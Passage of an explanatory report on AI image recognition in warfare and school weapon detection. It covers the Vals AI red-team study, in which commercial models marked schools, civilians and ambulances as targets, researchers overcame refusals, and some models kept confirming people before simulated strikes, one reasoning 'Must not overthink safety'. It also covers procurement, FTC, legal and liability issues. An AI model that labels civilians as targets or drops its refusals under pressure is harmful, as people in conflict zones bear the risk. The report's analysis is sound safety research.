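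None of the tests asked a model to decide on a strike. The models usually rejected such requests, according to UA.News' *Vals startup finds AI can be induced to label civilians as targets*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting. Jaff told Bloomberg, in a report carried by NDTV, that he came up with the method in late October. The study therefore took less than a month, which may be one reason it leaves some obvious questions open.

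### Results under ordinary instructions

The second column shows how often each model marked at least one target in the drone pictures. The third shows the number of trials in which each model marked the school. Bloomberg gives this number for Opus 5.5 and the OpenAI models, and the other counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model | Marked any target, drone pictures | Marked the Minab school | 95% interval for the school |
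|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 79% | 11 of 32 | 20–52% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 78% | 10 of 32 | 18–49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 71% | 22 of 32 | 51–82% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 13 of 32 | 26–58% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0 of 32 | 0–11% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 0 of 32 | 0–11% |

The intervals come from Wilson's formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a share. If a model marks the school in a share *p* of *n* trials, the two ends of the interval are:

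(*p* + *z*² ÷ 2*n* ± *z* × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n* + *z*² ÷ 4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*² ÷ *n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. Opus 5.5 has *p* = 22 ÷ 32 = 0.6875, which gives an interval of 0.667 ± 0.153, or 51% to 82%. For GPT-6.1 Sol, *p* is 0 and the interval is 0% to 11%. Zero out of 32 is a good result, but a model that marks the school one time in 20 would have a 19% chance of never marking it in 32 trials.

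Chance would rarely produce a gap as large as the one between Opus 5.5 and Kimi, the next-highest model from another company. The differences among Sonnet 5.5, Kimi and DeepSeek are small enough that they could be due to chance.

All of these trials used pictures of the same school, so the intervals from repeating the question 32 times show only how much a model's answers vary on those pictures. To estimate how often a model would mark schools in general, testers would need pictures of many schools, some beside military sites and some far from any.

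### Marking a target and misidentifying one

In the drone test, a model that draws one box counts as having marked a target, whether the box is around a tank or an ambulance. The 6% and the 79% therefore rank the models by how often they did what the researchers asked. A ranking by how well they recognized objects would look very different. OpenAI's models mostly refused or returned empty lists, according to CNews' *ИИ-модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google при тестировании наводили дроны на скорую* (2026), a Russian report on the study. On a recognition test, an empty list for a view with a tank in it would be a missed target, so GPT-6 Astra would probably have come near the bottom.

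The Minab test comes closer to measuring misidentification, because the researchers knew that the building was a school. But a low rate of marking the school may still come from refusals. If a model marks anything in only 2 of 32 trials, and neither mark falls on the school, its published rate is zero, but two marks are almost no evidence of whether it can tell a school from a barracks. Jaff and Ozerov could often overcome refusals, and the three OpenAI models then marked the school in 9, 11 and 13 of 32 trials. Under ordinary instructions, these models had avoided marking it largely because they declined the task. Refusal is still useful, because a model that declines has not pointed anyone to a school.

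The counting rule could also push the rates up, because a loose box around the whole compound may cover the school next door even if the model has not singled the school out. The count therefore depends as much on how precisely a model can place a box as on what it recognises. Jaff and Ozerov could check this by comparing the trials that used boxes with those that used points. In a weapon, though, a loose box that happens to cover a school is no safer than one that covers it because the model mistook the school for the target.

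The number of buildings a model marks also affects how often it marks the school by chance. If a picture shows 20 buildings, a model that picks one at random will mark the school in 5% of trials, one that picks three will do so in 15%, and one that marks all 20 will do so every time. A request for "military targets" implies that the picture contains some, and a model asked for three may mark three even if its confidence is high for only two. Leading questions of this kind caused many errors in Wang and colleagues' tests on ordinary photographs.

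The researchers could separate the possible causes by showing a model the same picture in a fresh conversation and asking neutrally what each building is used for. If the model calls the school a barracks, it has made a recognition error. If it calls the building a school but still marks it as a target when asked for targets, it has recognized the building correctly, and the error is in how it uses that information. Better training pictures would help with the first problem but not the second.

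### Civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers

Opus 5.5 marked 14 civilians in one of the pictures published with the study, and also marked ambulances and medics, according to NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing*. Several models, including Anthropic's, marked surrendering soldiers. Albeu reports that models also failed to treat journalists in clearly visible press vests as protected.

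These examples prove that the errors happen, but neither account gives a rate for any of these groups, so the word "often" in Vals AI's subtitle is hard to assess. Two rates would help: the share of civilians in the pictures that a model marks, and the share of its marks that fall on civilians. Suppose the pictures contain 400 soldiers and military vehicles and 300 civilians, and a model marks 320 of the first group and 30 of the second. It has marked one civilian in ten, and about one in 12 of its marks is wrong. A second model that marks only 20 soldiers and 20 civilians puts fewer civilians at risk, but half of its marks are wrong. The headline figure, at least one target per response, can't be used to tell these models apart.

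The groups also involve different mistakes. A model that marks an ambulance may have mistaken it for a military truck, while one that marks a man with his hands up has probably recognised a soldier correctly but missed his surrender, which protects him under the law of armed conflict. Military planners treat identifying something and deciding whether it is a lawful target as separate steps. benvanroo's *Measuring the Machines that Kill* lists six functions that the US Army's Scarlet Dragon exercises use: identifying things of interest, locating them, filtering them down to lawful targets, ranking them, assigning them to a firing unit and firing. Jaff and Ozerov's request combined at least the first three, so a wrong box doesn't show which of them failed.

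### Models that kept reporting people

The second test contains hardly any recognition errors of this sort. Bloomberg says the models continued to identify civilians as military targets after strikes, but in the replies that Vals AI reproduces, the models state only that there is a person below. Those replies were correct about what the picture showed. The problem is that the models kept giving them after receiving pictures of the strikes' results.

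GPT-6 Astra stopped in round 7, GPT-6.1 Sol in round 9 and Opus 5.5 in round 18, according to Albeu. By then Opus 5.5 had helped identify four adults and two small children who were hit in the simulation. It wrote that its answers "appear to be serving as the confirmation step before strikes on people". Five other models, including Kimi and DeepSeek, continued to the end. Kimi's written reasoning included the line "Must not overthink safety". In a version where the model also steered the drone, Gemini 4 Carbon began sending it only to places without people.

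This result is relevant to an earlier section's recommendation that agents be made to look at the original image again before taking a serious action. A second look can correct a wrong label, but it doesn't help when the model labels the image correctly and still chooses the wrong action.

### Anthropic's newer and older models

Jaff and Ozerov also ran older models on the satellite pictures. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, marked at least one target in 6% of responses, and Opus 5.5 did so in 92%. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44% to 13%.

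The researchers link Anthropic's increase to the new constitution the company published in January 2026, which sets out how Claude should behave. They say it lacks the earlier version's emphasis on peacefulness. The timing fits that explanation, but Opus 4.5 and Opus 5.5 must differ in many other ways. The newer model may be better at finding buildings from above, or may refuse fewer requests of every kind. To isolate the cause, someone would have to train the same model twice with different constitutions, which only Anthropic could do. Its spokesperson did not directly answer Bloomberg's questions on this point.

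### The companies' replies

Anthropic acknowledged that the outcomes were "not acceptable" and said that the examples clearly broke its rules. According to NDTV, the rules it announced on 8 October 2026 forbid using Claude to build targeting software or to turn drones into weapons. Anthropic says that it bans users who do this and that it had begun work on additional safeguards before Vals AI's report. It also says that current frontier systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. It told Bloomberg that the study tested Claude's image recognition, not its competence or involvement in real military operations.

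The last point is correct about military operations, but it is an odd description of the study, because the headline figures are a poor measure of recognition. They measure whether the models follow their companies' own rules, and the study is strong evidence on that question. No filter blocked any of the researchers' requests, although the same companies filter requests about biological weapons and cyberattacks. Without a filter, when a model doesn't follow a rule, enforcement depends on the company noticing the account afterwards. Anthropic does find some of these accounts, and in September it described how it had disrupted malicious uses of its models, including the development of vision systems for drones.

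OpenAI said it prohibits using its public models to facilitate violence or for unapproved national security purposes, and that it suspends accounts that break the rules. It is developing further safeguards against misuse involving drones and drone software. According to Albeu, at least one company told Vals AI that the findings exposed a serious gap in its protections.

Vals AI wants companies to filter out requests to find all the military targets in a picture before those requests reach the model. Such a filter would have prevented much of the study. It would also hinder journalists and human rights investigators who use the same kind of question to check war footage, so it would need some exceptions. And it can't cover the open-weight models in the study, which anyone can download and run without the developer's servers.

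### How far the results apply to real weapons

Jaff and Ozerov ran test prompts on commercial models and left out legal checks, human oversight and existing military procedure. They could not test the versions tailored for government. Those versions might refuse fewer requests, since their customers have approved uses for them, and might also recognise more in the images, but the study gives no evidence either way.

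The models are also too slow to steer an attacking drone. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 140 metres in five seconds, so a model that took five seconds to answer would describe a place the drone had already left. Small drones lack the computing power to run a large model on board. The study did not connect any model to a weapon.

A more immediate risk, according to the researchers, is that someone uses these models to label combat video in bulk and trains a small, fast detector on the labels. If some labels wrongly mark ambulances as targets, the detector learns to classify ambulances as targets, and the general-purpose model is no longer involved and cannot refuse. This seems plausible because labelling can be done long before any flight, so speed hardly matters. The researchers did not train such a detector, so it is unknown how many of the labelling errors it would repeat.

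### Published accuracy of military image recognition

The natural comparison would be the dedicated object detectors that armies have used for years, but few performance figures are public, and those are old. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by Defense One in December 2021, describes an experimental US Air Force program trained to find a missile in pictures taken at an angle. On pictures taken from almost directly overhead, it was right about 25% of the time, according to Major General Daniel Simpson, although its confidence was 90%. Gun detectors trained on photographs fail in much the same way when used with an unfamiliar corridor camera.

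In February 2024, Bloomberg's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* reported figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps on Maven, the Pentagon's main system for finding targets in images and other data. Soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time, compared with about 60% for Maven. In snow, Maven's accuracy fell to about 30%.

These numbers measure how often the system recognised tanks. They don't measure how often it mistook other vehicles, such as tractors, for tanks, which matters more to civilians. Suppose satellite images of a region show 50 tanks and 9,950 other vehicles. A system that finds 60% of the tanks and mislabels 1% of the other vehicles as tanks produces 30 correct labels and about 100 wrong ones, so fewer than a quarter of the vehicles it labels as tanks are tanks.

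The newer of these figures is more than two years old, and the systems have probably improved since then. benvanroo reports that one Maven function was trained on at least four million labelled military objects. That number doesn't show how often the function makes mistakes, though, and no more recent accuracy figure for Maven appears to be public.

### The strike on the school in Minab

The school in the satellite test was the Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab, which a strike hit on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran. Iran says the strike killed at least 168 people, most of them schoolgirls, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). The Associated Press later reconstructed the attack and concluded that it was likely a US strike that killed more than 100 children, according to Airwars' *As the Pentagon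 stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike*. The US administration at first blamed Iran without giving evidence. Five months later, it had neither accepted responsibility nor released its findings, and in November a Pentagon official said the investigation was still continuing.

The US military used language models in Iran to identify and prioritise targets, according to Opinio Juris. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises earlier reports that Claude was embedded in Maven, which Palantir supplies, and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the campaign's first day. These reports don't show that Claude suggested the school. Vals AI's test can't show this either, because it took place eight months later and used newer pictures and a simpler request.

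Reporting on the cause points mainly to bad records. Briefly's *AI got the blame for the Iran school bombing* says that a US intelligence database still listed the building as a military facility because nobody had updated the entry after the building became a school. According to a Los Angeles Times report cited by The Decoder, an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unheeded, and the relevant systems did not exchange data. If this is right, the mistake could have happened without any software misreading an image.

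AI may still have made the mistake harder to catch. Bloomberg reported in September that flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI all played a role, and that some staff at US Central Command had leaned too heavily on Maven to select targets. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Both could be true, because software that correctly passes on a wrong entry has not malfunctioned but can make the entry look freshly checked. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which analyses the strike, stresses that language models produce probabilistic outputs. A name on a target list doesn't show that uncertainty, just as a "confirm" button doesn't show how unsure a reviewer was about a gun.

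The pace also matters. One thousand suggestions in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had split them and worked around the clock, each would have had about 14 minutes per target to look for a reason not to strike. How many people checked the list, and for how long, is not public.

A current picture could have shown that the entry was outdated. The photographs from 2024 and 2025 show the wall, and one of them shows children in a playground. An AI system could in principle compare every listed target with the latest image and warn when the two no longer match. The Vals AI results are discouraging, because Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 of 32 trials on such pictures. But they don't rule the idea out, since nobody in the study asked the model whether the building might be a school.

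A false report of weapons components on a Chinese ship came from a chatbot reading intelligence rather than from an image, so a more accurate vision model would not have prevented it. The mistake resembles the database error more than anything in the Vals AI test. An officer who receives such a report needs to see the passage the chatbot relied on, just as a reviewer of gun alerts needs to see the video.

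## Independent testing, contracts and legal responsibility

A school district can't inspect its supplier's model, but it can decide how to try the product, what to demand in the contract and when to stop paying. Hempfield Area School District in Pennsylvania tried a new weapons sensor on terms that allowed a refund, and had switched it off by November 2026.

### The Hempfield trial

*Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector* (Reese, 2025) describes a school district's trial of CurvePoint's Wi-AI, a sensor that uses Wi-Fi signals instead of a camera. The trial is a useful example of how to buy such a system, but it is not evidence of how well vision models recognise guns. Installation at five high school doorways was free, and the district agreed to pay a monitoring fee of $60,000 a year for three years. CurvePoint reported 95% accuracy and a 4% false-positive rate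 in laboratory tests. It had trained the model on handguns and long guns, but not yet on knives, and had not tested it on home-made guns.

The sensors went in that December, and testing was supposed to last until April. The school planned to start using the system in late September 2026 but put it on hold, according to CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system*. The system had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, which could have made Wi-AI the school's main security system. Superintendent Mark Holtzman said, "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," as quoted in TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026).

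That remark is the only public result. Neither the district nor CurvePoint has published how many alerts there were, how many people walked past, or whether anyone carried a test weapon through the doors.

The 95% accuracy target was also a poor one because guns are so rare. A sensor that flags 50 out of 1,000 unarmed students meets the target, even if it can never detect a gun. Hempfield needed separate limits for false alerts and missed test weapons.

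CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed "environmental challenges" and said that the school had been a test site, not an operational deployment. That description is fair, and the trial was useful because it kept a weak product out of service. The district will get its money back because the system never went into full-time use. The district kept its OpenGate walk-through detectors and in September bought five more for its elementary schools for about $121,000, according to CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District to install weapon detection systems in elementary schools*.

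Trials also have drawbacks. Staff have to run them, and at Hempfield the system kept collecting training data from students inside the building. Before a trial, a district should ask who will own the data and whether parents can refuse to have their children's data collected.

### The Federal Trade Commission's case against Evolv

The FTC, the US consumer protection agency, took Evolv to court in November 2024 over its advertising for walk-through scanners, which were then in more than 800 schools. The agency alleged that Evolv had falsely claimed its scanners would:

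- detect all weapons
- ignore harmless items without anyone having to take them out of a pocket or bag
- detect weapons faster and more accurately than metal detectors
- reduce false alarms
- cut labour costs by 70% compared with metal detectors.

Its main example was the seven-inch knife that the scanners missed at the Utica school in 2022. School officials then raised their sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate reached 50%.

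A second count concerned the NCS4 test that Evolv had advertised as independent. According to *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024), the complaint alleged that Evolv had not disclosed that it helped design the test and edit the report. Evolv published a 25-page version of the report. NBC Chicago reported that a 52-page version, which became public by mistake, put the detection rate for knives at 58%.

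Evolv settled without admitting anything, and a magistrate judge signed the agreed order on 5 December 2024. Its text, attached to the FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024), bars Evolv from making claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or test results unless it already has reliable evidence for them. Qualified people must have carried out the tests objectively, using methods their profession accepts. For ten years, Evolv must also keep records of its advertisements and customer complaints.

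The order gave some schools 60 days to cancel their contracts. They had to have signed between April 2022 and June 2023, and the order excluded any school or district that had:

- run a pilot of at least 30 days before buying
- bought 15 or more scanners
- added scanners more than 45 days after first using them.

These exclusions presumably rest on the idea that such customers knew how the scanners performed. If so, a district that runs a trial weakens its argument that the advertising misled it, which is one more reason to write the trial's results into the contract.

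Evolv reported that it made the offer to 65 districts and that five accepted, according to Blad. The other 60 may have been satisfied, but cancelling also meant finding a replacement, and schools got no refund for past payments. Ferguson explains that since a 2021 Supreme Court ruling, the provision the FTC sued under has allowed orders about present and future conduct but not repayment for the past. Another commissioner, Melissa Holyoak, thought even the right to cancel went beyond the agency's powers.

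Evolv said it was pleased that the FTC "did not challenge the fundamental effectiveness of our technology", according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024). That statement plays down the FTC's complaint, which was about missed guns and knives. The EFF, a digital rights group, concluded that the technology does far less than the company had claimed. The case was settled, so no court decided which of them is right.

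The order covers any product that Evolv sells, but it doesn't bind ZeroEyes, Omnilert or VOLT AI. The law against deceptive advertising applies to them too, but the FTC would have to bring and prove a new case. The order also doesn't set a minimum detection rate or require Evolv to publish its evidence. A buyer of camera software can still apply the same standard by asking the supplier for the tests behind each claim in its brochure before signing a contract.

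### Figures a contract can demand

A contract can turn an advertising claim into a promise with a number, and say what happens if the supplier misses it. The easiest number to write down is the share of staged passes with a visible replica gun that trigger an alert. But a short test often gives the wrong answer. If the software finds a share *r* of visible guns, the chance of exactly *k* alerts in *n* independent passes is:

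*n*! ÷ (*k*! × (*n* − *k*)!) × *r*^*k* × (1 − *r*)^(*n* − *k*)

Adding up this chance for every passing result shows how often a rule makes each kind of mistake.

| Rule for accepting the software | Rejects software that finds 90% of guns | Accepts software that finds only 80% |
|---|---|---|
| At least 27 alerts in 30 passes | 35% of the time | 12% of the time |
| At least 86 alerts in 100 passes | 7% of the time | 8% of the time |

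The longer test is much fairer to both sides, and at two minutes a pass it takes a little over three hours. The district should repeat it after every major software update, because the supplier can change the model or the threshold without changing the cameras.

Testers also need to split the result by lighting. Suppose 80 of the 100 passes take place in daylight and 20 after dark, and the software finds 95% of the guns by day but 60% at night. It produces 88 alerts and passes the test, even though it would miss two in five guns during evening football practice. A separate minimum detection rate for dark conditions would prevent the strong daylight result from hiding the weak one at night.

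To limit false alarms, the contract can cap the number of alerts per camera per month, counted both before and after the supplier's own review. The monthly report should include the share of alerts triggered by real guns, but this share is a bad target because it will be zero in a school where nobody brings a gun, however good the software is. A supplier could also improve the share by raising the alert threshold, which would make the software miss more guns.

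Results by skin tone are harder to compare within one district, because a useful comparison requires many false alarms. The supplier can pool false alarms from all its customers. The contract can require the supplier to make this comparison every year, report the counts for each group, and investigate any gap too large to be due to chance.

All of this helps only if the district has a remedy when the software fails. Hempfield's refund is a good model. A district can also withhold part of the fee until the software passes, or keep the right to end the contract without a penalty.

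Small districts may lack the bargaining power to get such terms, although several could buy together. A supplier can reasonably object to publishing test results for each camera, because they would show an attacker which cameras miss guns, but that objection doesn't apply to totals for a district. Jacobs reports that a parent in Seminole County has asked for statistics of this kind.

### Maryland's two-year study

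Maryland passed House Bill 782 in 2025, before the Kenwood alarm. It requires the Maryland Center for School Safety, a state agency, to study how middle and high schools can best detect deadly weapons and report them quickly to the police. The center published its first findings in *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025). All 24 of the state's school systems answered its survey.

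| Equipment | Systems using it | Systems considering it |
|---|---|---|
| Handheld metal detectors | 14 | 2 |
| Walk-through detectors | 6 | 6 |
| Walk-through detectors with AI | 3 | 0 |
| Camera software with AI | 4 | 6 |
| Gunshot detectors | 1 | 1 |

Fifteen systems used only handheld detectors, mainly because of cost and staffing. The center also found that no system on the list is 100% accurate and that a person therefore has to verify every alert.

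Seven school systems reported that their equipment had made schools safer, and some described a "huge deterrent effect". But the center concluded that no definitive research shows these systems reduce incidents. The main national evidence it cites is a 2011 review of metal detector studies, which is too old and covers too different a technology to settle the question for cameras.

The interim report names no products and contains no accuracy tests. The final report, due by 1 December 2026, must cover more. Maryland law requires the center to request "any available assessment" of each technology's efficacy, bias, privacy and risk management, among other things, but doesn't require it to commission tests. Hardly any independent tests of camera software are public, so the center may receive mostly the suppliers' own. The law also keeps information about individual schools out of the public record,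 so parents will not learn from the study how their own school's system performs.

### Laws that favour one supplier

States also use grants to influence what schools buy. In several states where ZeroEyes has registered lobbyists, lawmakers have passed purchasing rules that effectively make the company the only approved supplier, according to Jacobs. Critics say these rules shut out competitors and cut short debate about whether the technology works.

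The Kansas funding that the governor vetoed in 2024 shows how a law can limit funding to one company without naming it. The Associated Press reported at the time that the software had to be patented, already be in use in at least 30 states, recognise at least 300 subclasses of firearm, and have a federal anti-terrorism designation. Only ZeroEyes met all the conditions.

A product's use in 30 states shows how widely it has sold, and a long list of firearms it can detect doesn't show how often it mistakes a clarinet for a gun. Legislators can defend such conditions as a way to keep untested start-ups out of schools, but a grant law could instead fund any product that passes the same staged test.

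School districts can narrow their own choice of vendor. Baltimore City's district paid more than $5 million for its Evolv scanners, and school officials confirmed to CBS News that it bought them without competing bids. In Jefferson County, Kentucky, an official presented the school board with a scanner proposal that covered only technology that Evolv offered, though the official rarely mentioned the company by name, according to Louisville Public Media (2023). The district then agreed to pay $11.7 million over two years.

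### Standards and the EU AI Act

There seems to be no public standard or certification for visual gun detection. The US National Institute of Justice has for decades had a standard for walk-through metal detectors that specifies the objects they must detect. Suppliers of camera software may hold certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, but these concern data security. The federal anti-terrorism designation is the closest equivalent to a certification, but it does not come with published error rates.

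The UK Home Office's i-LIDS programme tested camera software that looks for intruders or abandoned bags, and held back some of its footage so that developers could not train on it. A similar collection of staged gun videos would let buyers compare products on footage that no supplier had seen. It would need new footage regularly, and it would not replace a test on a school's own cameras.

The EU AI Act does not name weapon detection among the high-risk uses in its Annex III. The entries on education cover admissions, grading, placement and cheating in exams. Those on law enforcement cover matters such as lie detectors, the reliability of evidence and the risk that a person will offend. A detector that looks only for guns and shows the picture to a reviewer therefore probably isn't high-risk. Two additions could change that:

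- Face recognition would bring in the entry on biometrics.
- The Act also lists systems intended to dispatch the police or set their priorities, which might cover software that calls out a patrol automatically.

The Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

An amendment delayed the duties for Annex III systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). Suppliers of high-risk systems must then state each system's accuracy in the instructions for use and design it so that the people overseeing it can stay aware of automation bias. Both duties would be useful for gun detection, which is an argument for naming it in Annex III, although a stated accuracy means little without an agreed test.

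### Who may have to pay

An error usually involves several parties, and each can blame another. In another lawsuit over a school stabbing, the company that installed the scanners blamed both Evolv and the victim, according to an IPVM headline.

| Party | What a claimant would try to show | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | The product was defective, its reviewers were careless, or its advertising misled buyers | The district knew the limits and made the final decision |
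| Installer | It chose or set up the cameras badly | It followed the district's instructions |
| School | It had no adequate procedure, or staff ignored it | Legal immunity, or staff acted reasonably in an emergency |
| Police | They had no sufficient reason for the stop, or used too much force | They acted on what they knew at the time |

In one of the two pending lawsuits, the Antioch survivor is suing the supplier and the installer over a missed gun. In the other, the Kenwood students are suing the supplier, the school authorities and the police over a false alarm. Camera coverage matters mainly in the Antioch case, and whether an alert was cancelled matters mainly in the Kenwood case.

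State law affects who pays. Suppose a jury sets damages at $1 million and finds the supplier 70% and the installer 30% responsible for negligence. In Tennessee, each company would generally owe only its own share, so if the installer had gone bankrupt, the claimant would receive $700,000. In Maryland, the claimant can collect the full amount from either company, which can then seek a contribution from the other. Maryland also caps what a county or school board has to pay, which gives claimants a reason to sue a private company as well.

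A contract can shift the cost again through an indemnity, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses. An indemnity doesn't stop an injured student from suing both parties. A district that indemnifies its supplier may end up paying for the supplier's mistake, so it should at least exclude errors by the software and the supplier's reviewers from the indemnity. The federal anti-terrorism designation normally wouldn't protect a supplier after a false alarm, because its protection depends on an act of terrorism.

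How courts treat alerts affects when police can stop someone. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that an anonymous call about a young man with a gun at a bus stop did not by itself justify stopping and frisking him. It left open whether a lower standard might apply in schools. With a camera alert, unlike an anonymous call, officers can look at the picture. This helps them justify a stop if the object looks like a gun, but makes the stop harder to defend if they had the picture and didn't check it.

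A contract that sets out clear duties would reduce these disputes. It should state who chooses the cameras, who confirms an alert and who passes on a cancellation, and require logs that show when each of them acted.

### The case for deployment and the case against

Supporters' first argument is that the software can detect guns on cameras nobody watches. ZeroEyes co-founder Rob Huberty made this point when Temple University in Philadelphia connected 1,500 cameras to the company's system, and said that an alert reaches its operations centre within seconds (WHYY's *Temple deploys AI gun detection system* (2024)). As at Antioch, the software doesn't help if the attacker keeps the gun hidden.

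Software that uses existing cameras is also cheap. Maryland districts reported paying $100 to $300 per camera per year, plus about $3,000 per school upfront. Software on 40 cameras would cost $4,000 to $12,000 a year, plus fees for human review. A walk-through detector needs at least two people, and one district put the cost of a full-time employee at $82,000. Schools usually assign existing staff rather than hire, which takes those staff away from teaching or supervision. Cost is therefore a stronger objection to scanners than to camera software.

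Even so, schools could use the money and attention that weapon detection takes for other things. Maryland's school systems listed defective doors and locks, poor radio coverage and ageing cameras among their needs, and they often fix these before buying weapon detection.

Chuck Efstration, the Republican sponsor of Georgia's bill to require weapons detection at school entrances, compares schools with courthouses, which screen visitors even though someone might leave another door open. Students from Apalachee High School, where a shooting killed four people in 2024, told legislators that the new detectors made them feel safe. Kenneth Trump, a school safety consultant, answers that schools, unlike airports, do not have sealed areas. He wants a pause before any mandate, because states may pay for the equipment but not for the software contracts, repairs and staff that follow. A 2025 shooting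 at a Dallas school supports his point about sealed areas, because a classmate had let the gunman in through a locked side door.

A system can deter people only if they know about it. One Maryland district said its equipment prompted people to leave prohibited items in their cars. But some districts in the state no longer advertise their camera software, so it is unclear how the software could deter anyone.

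Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union objects most strongly to the danger false alarms pose to pupils. He told StateScoop that reporting that a student is armed can bring a police response that endangers that student and others nearby. According to the lawsuit described by Simpson, an officer at Kenwood told the boys after searching them, "Hey, thanks for not running away, that would have been a real problem." Better review would have prevented that stop, as supporters can point out, but pupils bear the risk until every district has such a review.

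Marlow also warns of false security, the belief that the system will catch a weapon when it often won't. Jamie Schmidt, who oversees safety at Hempfield, avoids this by treating each product as one layer of security. She told Reese that the district's ZeroEyes software can't find hidden weapons, so the district tried a sensor that might. It found out whether the sensor worked before relying on it.
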